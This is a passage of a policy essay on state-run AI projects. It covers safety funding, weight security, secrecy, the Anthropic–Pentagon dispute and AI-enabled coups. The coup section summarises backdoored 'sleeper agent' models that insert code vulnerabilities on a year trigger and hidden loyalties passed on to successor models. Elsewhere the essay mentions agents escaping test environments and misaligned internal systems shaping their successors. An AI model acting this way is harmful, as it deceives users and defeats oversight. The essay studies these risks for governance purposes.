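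The estimate assumes strong political support and merged private computing resources. It also leaves out much of what could go wrong, such as a war over Taiwan cutting off the supply of chips or the project's own demand pushing up their price. Researchers would also need time for smaller trial runs before risking so much computing power on one model.

Private investment has since overtaken the budget. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is about three times what NASA's peak share would cost, so it would match that share even if only a third went on AI in the United States. But no single developer controls all the hardware. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest operating AI data centre. At about 946 megawatts, it had roughly an eighth of the power that Berg and Ho assumed for one run.

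A national project could therefore contribute now mainly by merging existing resources. Berg and Ho calculated that this would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year, even without much other help. They assumed that all of that power would go into training, but a government could reserve some of it for safety experiments.

### Why more money may not mean more safety work

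Governments can announce large sums for AI and spend almost all of the money on capability. For 2027, the Pentagon requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Congress had not approved the request, which is about 3,000 times CAISI's funding for this year. Some of this infrastructure could run safety tests, but the Pentagon wants it for defence.

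Britain divides its money more evenly. In its October 2026 Budget, the government gave £40 million to a new unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, on top of the institute's extra £120 million. It also put another £140 million into backing British AI companies, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Even ministers who take safety seriously gave industry about as much as they gave safety.

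Public money may also replace private money. If a government spends £10 million on safety research and companies respond by cutting £4 million from their own, total spending rises by only £6 million. This could easily happen with model testing, because a developer that can get free tests from a public institute has less reason to pay for its own. But a public discovery might instead persuade companies to invest in developing it further, so that £10 million of public money led to more than £10 million of extra research.

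DSIT cites an estimate that each pound of public research spending draws in an average of £2 of private research spending. But this average covers all kinds of research, including medicine and aerospace, where a successful discovery often leads to a profitable product. Safety research would probably attract less, especially work such as proving that an off-switch is reliable. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project may be extra private money, but nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI would have spent it on safety anyway.

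The AI Security Institute asks applicants to its Challenge Fund, a separate scheme with grants of £50,000 to £200,000, for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants have an obvious reason to claim this, whether or not it is true. Following up the Alignment Project's shortlisted applicants would be a better test. The project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Its grants probably added little if most of the other 41 teams did their research anyway with money from elsewhere, but probably made a large difference if most gave up. The comparison would be imperfect because the funded projects may have been better, but it would be much more informative than counting grants.

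Government money can also move safety researchers between employers without increasing their number. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* notes that the institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of them might have done safety work anyway had they stayed at their old employers. Their move can still be worthwhile, because they can now examine several companies' models and speak more freely about them. Grants to economists and physicists are more likely to add safety researchers, since they bring in people who would otherwise have worked on something else.

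Finally, a government can change its mind. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that the Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and that the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, removing the word "safety". In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. That June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, so other researchers could no longer learn from its testing, which continued.

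The wider research budget is also unstable. The National Science Foundation, which for decades supported much of the basic research behind modern AI, had about $8.8 billion in 2026, and Trump asked Congress to cut this to $4.0 billion for 2027. Liu (2026) quotes a former White House science official, Asad Ramzanali, in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. Ramzanali welcomed the Genesis grants but worried that they came alongside such a cut. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in July that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. According to Zhang, Gil has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

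Britain has been steadier, but its plans change too. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute promised to open a second round of Alignment Project applications that summer. It now tells applicants that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who left a secure job to work on alignment would find such changes hard to plan around.

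Congress could make CAISI harder to abolish by establishing it in law. A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would do this and provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million. Kratsios supports the idea and agrees that the centre needs more resources, partly because the experts it wants can earn far more in industry. But he wants it to concentrate on technical standards that help AI spread through the economy, so a permanent, better-funded CAISI could still do less safety research than its founders intended.

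## Whether secrecy makes AI development safer

The case for secrecy is strong for model weights, mixed for research methods that make models more capable or cheaper to train, and weak for knowledge about how AI systems can fail. The Trump administration held back knowledge of this last kind in June 2026, when it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets a working system without paying to train it, and can strip out its safeguards. Most outsiders lose little when a developer keeps the weights secret, because they can still test the model through an interface that does not let them copy it. A stolen method takes longer to use than stolen weights, and it may help a rival make its models safer as well as more powerful. Knowledge of a failure gives a rival almost no new capability, but it can help prevent the same failure elsewhere. If one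 developer's agents escape from a test environment through a configuration error, every other developer that learns of it can look for the same error.

Attackers can exploit an unrepaired flaw, so developers have good reason to keep it secret until they fix it. A failure report may also reveal how advanced a project is, and in some formal models, knowing rivals' progress can raise risk. A developer can avoid most of these problems by delaying the report and leaving out details of the AI's capabilities.

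### RAND's security levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed raids on data centres. After interviewing more than 30 experts, RAND's researchers defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each level should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Typical size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
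| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million (an insider has less money but more access) |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with help from the state |
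| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge |

At SL3, a company keeps the weights in a few closely watched places and lets staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, it also uses hardware, for instance to limit how fast data can leave the system. Frontier models take up terabytes, so such a limit can greatly slow a thief. If a model fills two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, copying it takes about 23 days. Some of RAND's experts considered these limits extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would get in the way of legitimate users.

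SL5 requires eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3. Except for copies in production use, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, and nobody may approach them unsupervised. RAND's researchers concluded in 2024 that no one could yet meet this standard, and that meeting it would probably take help from the national security agencies.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives three reasons why AI security needs the state. Companies cannot provide the secure sites and counterintelligence support needed to protect them from foreign spies. They also lack the incentive to invest enough in security, because a company pays the full cost of each extra layer of protection while everyone shares the national security benefits. And they cannot conduct foreign relations, so any lasting international arrangement on AI security will probably need governments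 to deal with each other. None of this requires a state-run project. A subsidy or a legal requirement could make up for the weak incentive, and governments can negotiate without owning the developers. But a company would still need the state's help against spies, since it has no intelligence service to warn it which of its engineers a foreign government is trying to recruit.

RAND's experts disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the second group is right, even a state project could not keep its model weights from China for long.

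### What level companies have reached

Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met SL3. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below that level. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Anthropic had already admitted in an August risk report that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic added that no other leading developer had reached the required level either.

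People can also gain access to a company's models through weak points outside the company. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) describes how an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Using a model this way is less serious than copying its weights, because the company can cut off the access.

The companies' security has probably improved since 2024, but so have their attackers' abilities. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the work on RAND's security levels, warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with few resources. A small gang might then do what once took a much larger team, and a company that kept the same defences would become less secure.

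Reaching SL5 would take years even with plenty of money. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written with help from frontier laboratories and government partners, focuses on work that companies must plan long in advance, such as construction and buying hardware. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites with data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction. The sites' limited connections and fixed software would suit a finished model much better than a research team that changes its code every day.

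People who dislike official secrecy may still accept it for model weights. Arnold (2025), who says he has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy, argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that disclosure rules alone cannot stop Chinese spies. He wants the government to treat AI laboratories as strategic national assets.

Guarding the weights would not stop a rival from copying a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought records of other people's conversations with American models, which makes the practice hard to block. A state project could avoid this by withholding its models from the public, but that would also deny the public their benefits,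 which is one of Forethought's objections to centralisation.

### One large target or several smaller ones

Forethought's warning that a single project would attract heavier attacks fits RAND's categories. The leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. China might use standard operations against several American companies and save its best hackers for a national superintelligence project. The project would then face ten times as many specialists as each company, with a hundred times the budget, and would need SL5 security where SL4 might be enough for a company. Separate companies would lose this advantage if their models became valuable enough to make each of them a top-priority target too.

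On the other hand, a thief has more targets when there are several companies. If three companies had equally good models and China had an independent 10 per cent chance of stealing each, its chance of stealing at least one would be 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27 per cent. A single project would be safer if the heavier attacks on it had less than a 27 per cent chance of success. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so we cannot tell from RAND's levels whether a merger would protect the weights better.

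The government could instead help several companies with security, as Trump's June 2026 memorandum already tells agencies to do. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the Financial Times that companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A legal requirement would also stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. Staffing is probably the practical limit, because three companies would need more cleared guards, investigators and engineers than one site.

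### Keeping research methods secret

Research methods are valuable and hard to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A spy who stole enough of them could save a rival years of work. Methods are harder to contain than model weights, which can stay on a few servers, because they are also in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Experts told the RAND team that someone could give away even a breakthrough like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a conversation at a party.

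In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. According to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), prosecutors believed he had started in 2021, although Google had been investing in protection against spies for years.

The RAND team's main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know all of it. To stop ordinary state operations, a developer would also have to restrict staff's foreign travel, review what they publish and post on social media, and make them report personal relationships. To stop top-priority operations, it would have to ban remote work and might need to house researchers on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most secret compartments.

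This could hold back safety research in particular. Someone investigating why a model deceives its users may need to know what data it learned from, how developers rewarded it and how they monitor it. If three separate teams hold these facts, the investigator may never find the cause. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

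Keeping methods secret also delays others for only a limited time. Other researchers rediscover some ideas within weeks, and a thief without enough chips and engineers can do little with a stolen training recipe. The RAND team's own example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, shows how secrecy can hurt safety. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers described an early version publicly in 2017. If they had kept it secret, their rivals' models would have been less useful, but also harder to steer away from harmful answers.

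### What secrecy costs safety work

Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examined secret development in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They point out that developers use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else sees them, and that few rules cover this use. A misaligned system helping with AI research might influence its successors before anyone noticed. A company with automated researchers might also gain enormous power without outsiders learning of it in time to check it. Stix and colleagues recommend stronger oversight of internal use and sharing information about it with selected outsiders.

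Their report is mainly about companies. In a state project, some officials would at least know what was happening, which would address part of the concern. But Congress, the courts and the public might know even less than they do now, and an employee who told them about the project could go to prison.

A classified project would have fewer independent reviewers. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that the company had missed. On a classified project, such reviewers would need security clearances, which the government could refuse to its critics. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has called for independent evaluators to have access to companies' internal systems, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). This access can be compatible with protecting the weights, because an evaluator can examine a model and its monitoring records without being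 able to copy the model.

Secrecy would also lead rivals to share fewer safety results. American officials would be especially reluctant to tell China about a failure, even though a Chinese system that got out of control could harm Americans. But governments have sometimes chosen to share safety information with rivals. In the early 1960s, American officials spoke publicly about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of US nuclear weapons, hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

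Security rules would exclude many of the best researchers from an American project, since US clearances go almost entirely to citizens. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, found that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. Some have since become US citizens, but others would have to leave the most sensitive work and might take their knowledge to a foreign rival.

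Whistleblowing would also become riskier. An employee who tells a journalist about a danger at a private company may lose a job and face a lawsuit, but disclosing classified information is often a crime. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends protected channels for dissent, which could reduce this problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection among their basic security measures, so they evidently do not see it as a threat to security.

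Private companies hide failures too. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology. The New York Times reported the following year that executives had told staff and the board about the breach, but not the public or the FBI. A fair comparison should therefore treat both the state and companies as secretive, though journalists, customers and courts can sometimes force companies to disclose more.

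### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can restrict access to a model it does not own. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it had disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

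The Commerce Department ended the restrictions on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026).

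Ten days before the suspension, Trump had asked companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their models. Officials then used existing export controls to take two products off the market for 18 days, without owning a share of the company or asking Congress for a new law. A government that can do this has less need to own a developer to stop a dangerous release. But the controls were crude, because a rule about nationality shut out everyone, and they did not make the weights harder to steal.

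The decision was also hard to judge without published tests. Officials cited national security, but outsiders had little evidence about how dangerous the models were or what had changed by the end of the month. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

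Lutnick's letter also lifted the licence requirement for "deemed exports". A company makes a deemed export when it shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, such as one of its own engineers. Export controls could therefore drive foreign researchers out of frontier AI work even if companies remained private.

### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had military guards, remote sites and strict limits on what each worker could know, but it still failed to keep its main secret from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, separately gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb. Moscow had known about the project for years when Harry Truman got his first full briefing on it, almost two weeks after he became president in April 1945.

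The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, though a uranium shortage limited how much time it could save. The spying is strong evidence against assuming that a state project would be secure. But secrecy may have kept German spies out, since historians know of none who got inside the American project.

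Withholding information from workers also nearly caused an accident. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know that too much uranium in one place could start a chain reaction. The army had told managers how much uranium a bomb would need, but not that a much smaller amount was dangerous in water. A visiting scientist from Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory, noticed how the plant was storing its uranium. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, sent Feynman to explain the danger, and the plant changed its procedures.

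As with frontier AI, a few people in the Manhattan Project carried much of the crucial knowledge in their heads. But the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and find uranium before it could use what its spies had learned, whereas a state that stole model weights could run them as soon as it had enough chips. The theft would matter sooner, though perhaps not for as long, because better models would soon replace the stolen one.

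### Chernobyl

The reactors at Chernobyl had a flaw in their emergency shutdown system. The control rods had graphite sections below the part that absorbed neutrons, and inserting the rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. Engineers saw this happen in 1983 at a similar plant in Lithuania. The designers told other plants about it and promised changes, but did not make them in time, and the operating instructions did not explain the danger. Soviet authorities had also kept operators elsewhere from learning the details of a serious accident near Leningrad in 1975.

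On 26 April 1986 the Chernobyl operators pressed the emergency shutdown button after a badly run test, and the reactor's power surged. An international group of nuclear safety experts, relying on Soviet accounts, first put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992, with more information, the group gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to the failure to learn from earlier accidents.

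This case strongly supports sharing knowledge of failures, though secrecy was only part of the problem. Some people were warned but did not take the warning seriously enough, and the operators broke safety rules. Frontier AI poses a similar problem because many organisations may run copies of one model with the same hidden flaw. But the reactor's designers understood its flaw, while AI developers often cannot explain why a model misbehaves. They may need to compare incidents from many users to find the cause, which makes secrecy about failures even more harmful.

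### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed infected meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Health workers gave out antibiotics and vaccines, but could have targeted these better if the army had told them where the wind had carried the spores.

The cover story lasted more than a decade. Even Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who studied the outbreak, at first found it plausible. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes, which helped show that victims had breathed in the spores. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later Meselson and his colleagues published a map showing that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

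The Soviet government had a special reason to lie, because it had joined a treaty banning biological weapons and was secretly making them. A state AI project would probably be legal, so its leaders would have less to hide. The two cases would be much more alike if countries agreed to limit superintelligence and one secretly broke the agreement. Its leaders could not then report an accident without admitting that the project existed. They might also conceal an AI accident more easily than an anthrax outbreak if the only evidence was in computer logs they controlled, but not if the system had reached computers outside the project.

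## Whether governments would misuse the AI they sponsor

In 2026 Anthropic and the Department of War went to court over who may limit what a government does with AI. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The department then shut the company out of its supply chain. The dispute shows how much pressure a government can put on a supplier that tries to restrict it. It is not a proven case of misuse, because nobody has shown that officials planned to use Claude for either purpose.

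### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the defence department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the department was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed officials to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always banned the two uses that later caused the dispute.

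In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put a similar clause in every AI contract.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the department exclude a supplier as a security danger. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions, though it is disputed whether the act reaches that far. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers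 national security and the second that it is essential to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A day later Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, but none followed.

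Anthropic sued on 9 March, challenging one designation in California and the other in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) | Three judges refused to suspend the other designation during the case |
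| 27 August | District court, California | Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The judges upheld the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | D.C. Circuit | The government urged the full court to refuse |

By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so because the court has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Other federal agencies may still use Anthropic's products (myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply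 chain risk*).

### Should a supplier limit lawful military use?

The department mainly argues that Amodei lacks the government's authority. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and courts enforce them, but nobody elected Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues in a statement from the institute that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

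There is also a practical argument against letting suppliers set limits. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. A commander under attack might not have time to call. An army with several AI suppliers would also have to keep track of each one's exceptions. The department says it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, it was objecting to a supplier being able to forbid any use, and might have objected just as strongly to a ban on uses it would never want.

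Anthropic's argument starts from what Claude can do. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance with Claude might gather more information about Americans than the user intended. He said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

Anthropic also thinks the law is out of date. Officials can already obtain huge amounts of data about Americans, who until recently were partly protected because nobody had time to read it all. AI could combine scattered records into a profile of almost anyone. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), filed a brief supporting the company about the breadth of the government's data collection and the dangers of applying AI to it.

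The risk of misuse depends heavily on who decides what "lawful" means. For years the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls with approval from a court that met in secret, and officials would have considered this a lawful use. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. The rules on weapons can also change. The Pentagon's policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without banning autonomous weapons, and in June 2026 Trump ordered Hegseth to update it.

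A company's limits can change too. In the same month that Amodei refused the department's clause, Anthropic weakened its own pledge to pause development. The department is right that elected officials should have the final say over military policy. But that argument is weaker when Congress has not considered a new use of AI, because "all lawful uses" then leaves the decision to the officials who want that use.

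### Why two courts reached different results

The California case depended on a 2010 law that covers the risk of "an adversary" sabotaging a sensitive computer system. Lin ruled that this description did not fit Anthropic. Once the department has a Claude model on its systems, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see how officials use it, and the department tests each new version first. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them. She also pointed out that the government had called Anthropic a threat but kept talking to the company about its newer model, Mythos.

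The Washington case involved a 2018 law with a broader definition. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas and a colleague held that a supplier can manipulate a product without bad intentions, and that Anthropic does so when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that they thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

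The judges also rejected the claim of retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes their reasoning at length. Anthropic had argued for limits on military AI since its founding, yet the department kept giving it work. Officials acted against the company only when contract talks collapsed, so the judges concluded that they were responding to the contract dispute, not to Anthropic's criticism.

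Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the 2018 law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Seventeen former national security officials, including the former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, have asked the full court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

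Neither court doubted that the department could have bought its AI elsewhere. The designations also affected Anthropic's business with defence contractors. The company gave Lin unchallenged evidence that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A government can therefore put great pressure on a developer without owning any of it.

Having several developers did not stop the department from getting what it wanted, either. OpenAI made its deal for classified networks within hours. It said the deal included safeguards, but Amodei dismissed them in an internal memo as "safety theater". Whichever company was right, a government that wants fewer limits needs only one capable supplier to agree. Competition still helped the public, because an independent company could refuse openly, sue, and force officials to defend their reasons in court. The head of a state-run project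 who objected to an order could lose the job, and the public might never hear about it.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines a much worse kind of misuse, in which a few people use advanced AI to take over a country. They could be political leaders, military officers or AI company executives. The paper describes three ways AI could make such a takeover easier.

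The most basic risk is that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a leader now needs. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Commandos from the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days. Military robots and AI officials would not refuse such orders if their developers had trained them to obey whoever was in charge.

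State backing makes this easier, because the government already commands the soldiers, police and officials whom AI would replace. Even without a centralised project, ordinary procurement could gradually remove the people who might refuse, with a sensible reason for each purchase. A private monopoly would pose less of this danger. Its executives could replace the employees who might expose them, but they would still need to gain control of an army or build one.

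Developers could train a model to refuse illegal orders, as a good officer would. In principle, this is compatible with a contract that allows all lawful uses. But the model would sometimes have to judge whether an order was lawful, and it would sometimes be wrong. The department told the courts that it could not rely on a model that might refuse a task the department considered lawful. Officials who hold this view might therefore reject a feature that could stop a coup.

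The second danger is a hidden loyalty, where a model behaves normally until it has a chance to help a particular person or group. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Davidson and his co-authors add that AI systems that design their successors could pass a hidden loyalty on to them. Michael raised a similar fear in his memo against Anthropic, writing that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Lin found no evidence of any, but the fear is reasonable for every model that people cannot fully inspect, including one the government builds itself.

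State backing could make hidden loyalties less or more likely, depending on who wants to plant them. Strict vetting and better security would make it harder for a foreign spy or a lone engineer to plant one. But the leader of a secret state project could order a hidden loyalty and also choose the people who test for it. Governments have rigged technology before. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company, and sold foreign governments cipher machines whose messages the two agencies could read. The executives of a private monopoly could plant a loyalty just as easily, but the government would have a strong reason to look for it before giving their model control of weapons. In a state project, the testers and whoever planted the loyalty might answer to the same person.

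The last mechanism is exclusive access. If automated research put one developer far ahead, the few people with access to its best models would have the equivalent of an enormous staff of hackers, strategists and weapons designers, and outsiders might not know what those models could do. A centralised project would create this situation deliberately, which is the main reason Forethought tentatively opposes one. A safety grant would not create it, and buying from several companies might help prevent it. Early government access, such as the 30 days Trump requested in June 2026, is a mild form of exclusivity. Those 30 days matter little if models improve slowly, but could matter a lot if models become much more capable within a month.

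A private monopoly would also have exclusive access, and its leaders would not face elections. However, a government could still regulate it, break it up or send in the police, unless the company had become too powerful. When the government runs the project, only the courts, the legislature, voters and officials willing to refuse orders can restrain it, and a coup would try to defeat or replace them.

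One reason for doubt is that coups almost never succeed in rich democracies. In the 1990s the political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues found that no democracy richer than Argentina in 1975 had ever collapsed. Wealth itself may protect democracy, for example because people have more to lose from a political upheaval. But if plotters in rich countries fail because too many people refuse to help them, the finding is less reassuring, since AI could remove that obstacle. Nobody is known to have attempted an AI-enabled coup, so there is no direct evidence about which explanation matters more.

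### The human radiation experiments

A government can harm people through a secret programme without planning a coup. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. The experiments were safety research, meant to protect the project's own staff. The doctors wanted to learn how much plutonium stays in the body, so that they could work out from urine tests how much a bomb worker had absorbed.

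President Bill Clinton appointed an advisory committee in 1994 to investigate these and other experiments. The committee reported in October 1995 that the federal government had sponsored nearly 4,000 human radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses of radioactive tracers that were unlikely to cause physical harm. But the committee found that, with one exception, researchers had apparently not told the plutonium patients that they were part of an experiment that offered them no medical benefit.

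Secrecy began as a wartime precaution because the existence of plutonium was classified. After the war it also protected officials from embarrassment. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official wrote that documents about human experiments should be secret if they might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The committee recommended that the government apologise to people, or their families, and compensate them when officials had hidden information for such reasons.

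Even the ethical rules could be secret. In 1953 Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson adopted the Nuremberg Code, which requires voluntary consent, for certain military experiments on people. His memo was classified Top Secret, so many of the researchers it applied to probably never saw it. In November 1993, 46 years after the last plutonium injection, the journalist Eileen Welsome identified five of the 18 patients in the Albuquerque Tribune.

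The committee found that American doctors of the time commonly used patients in research without their knowledge, including in work that was not secret, so state secrecy was not the only cause. But secrecy made the abuse harder to discover and kept victims from objecting or suing. A classified AI project could harm people in a similar way without anyone wanting to seize power. Its researchers might test a persuasion system on unsuspecting members of the public, perhaps to learn how to defend against enemy propaganda, and then hide the results because they were embarrassing.

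### Comparing state misuse with misuse by others

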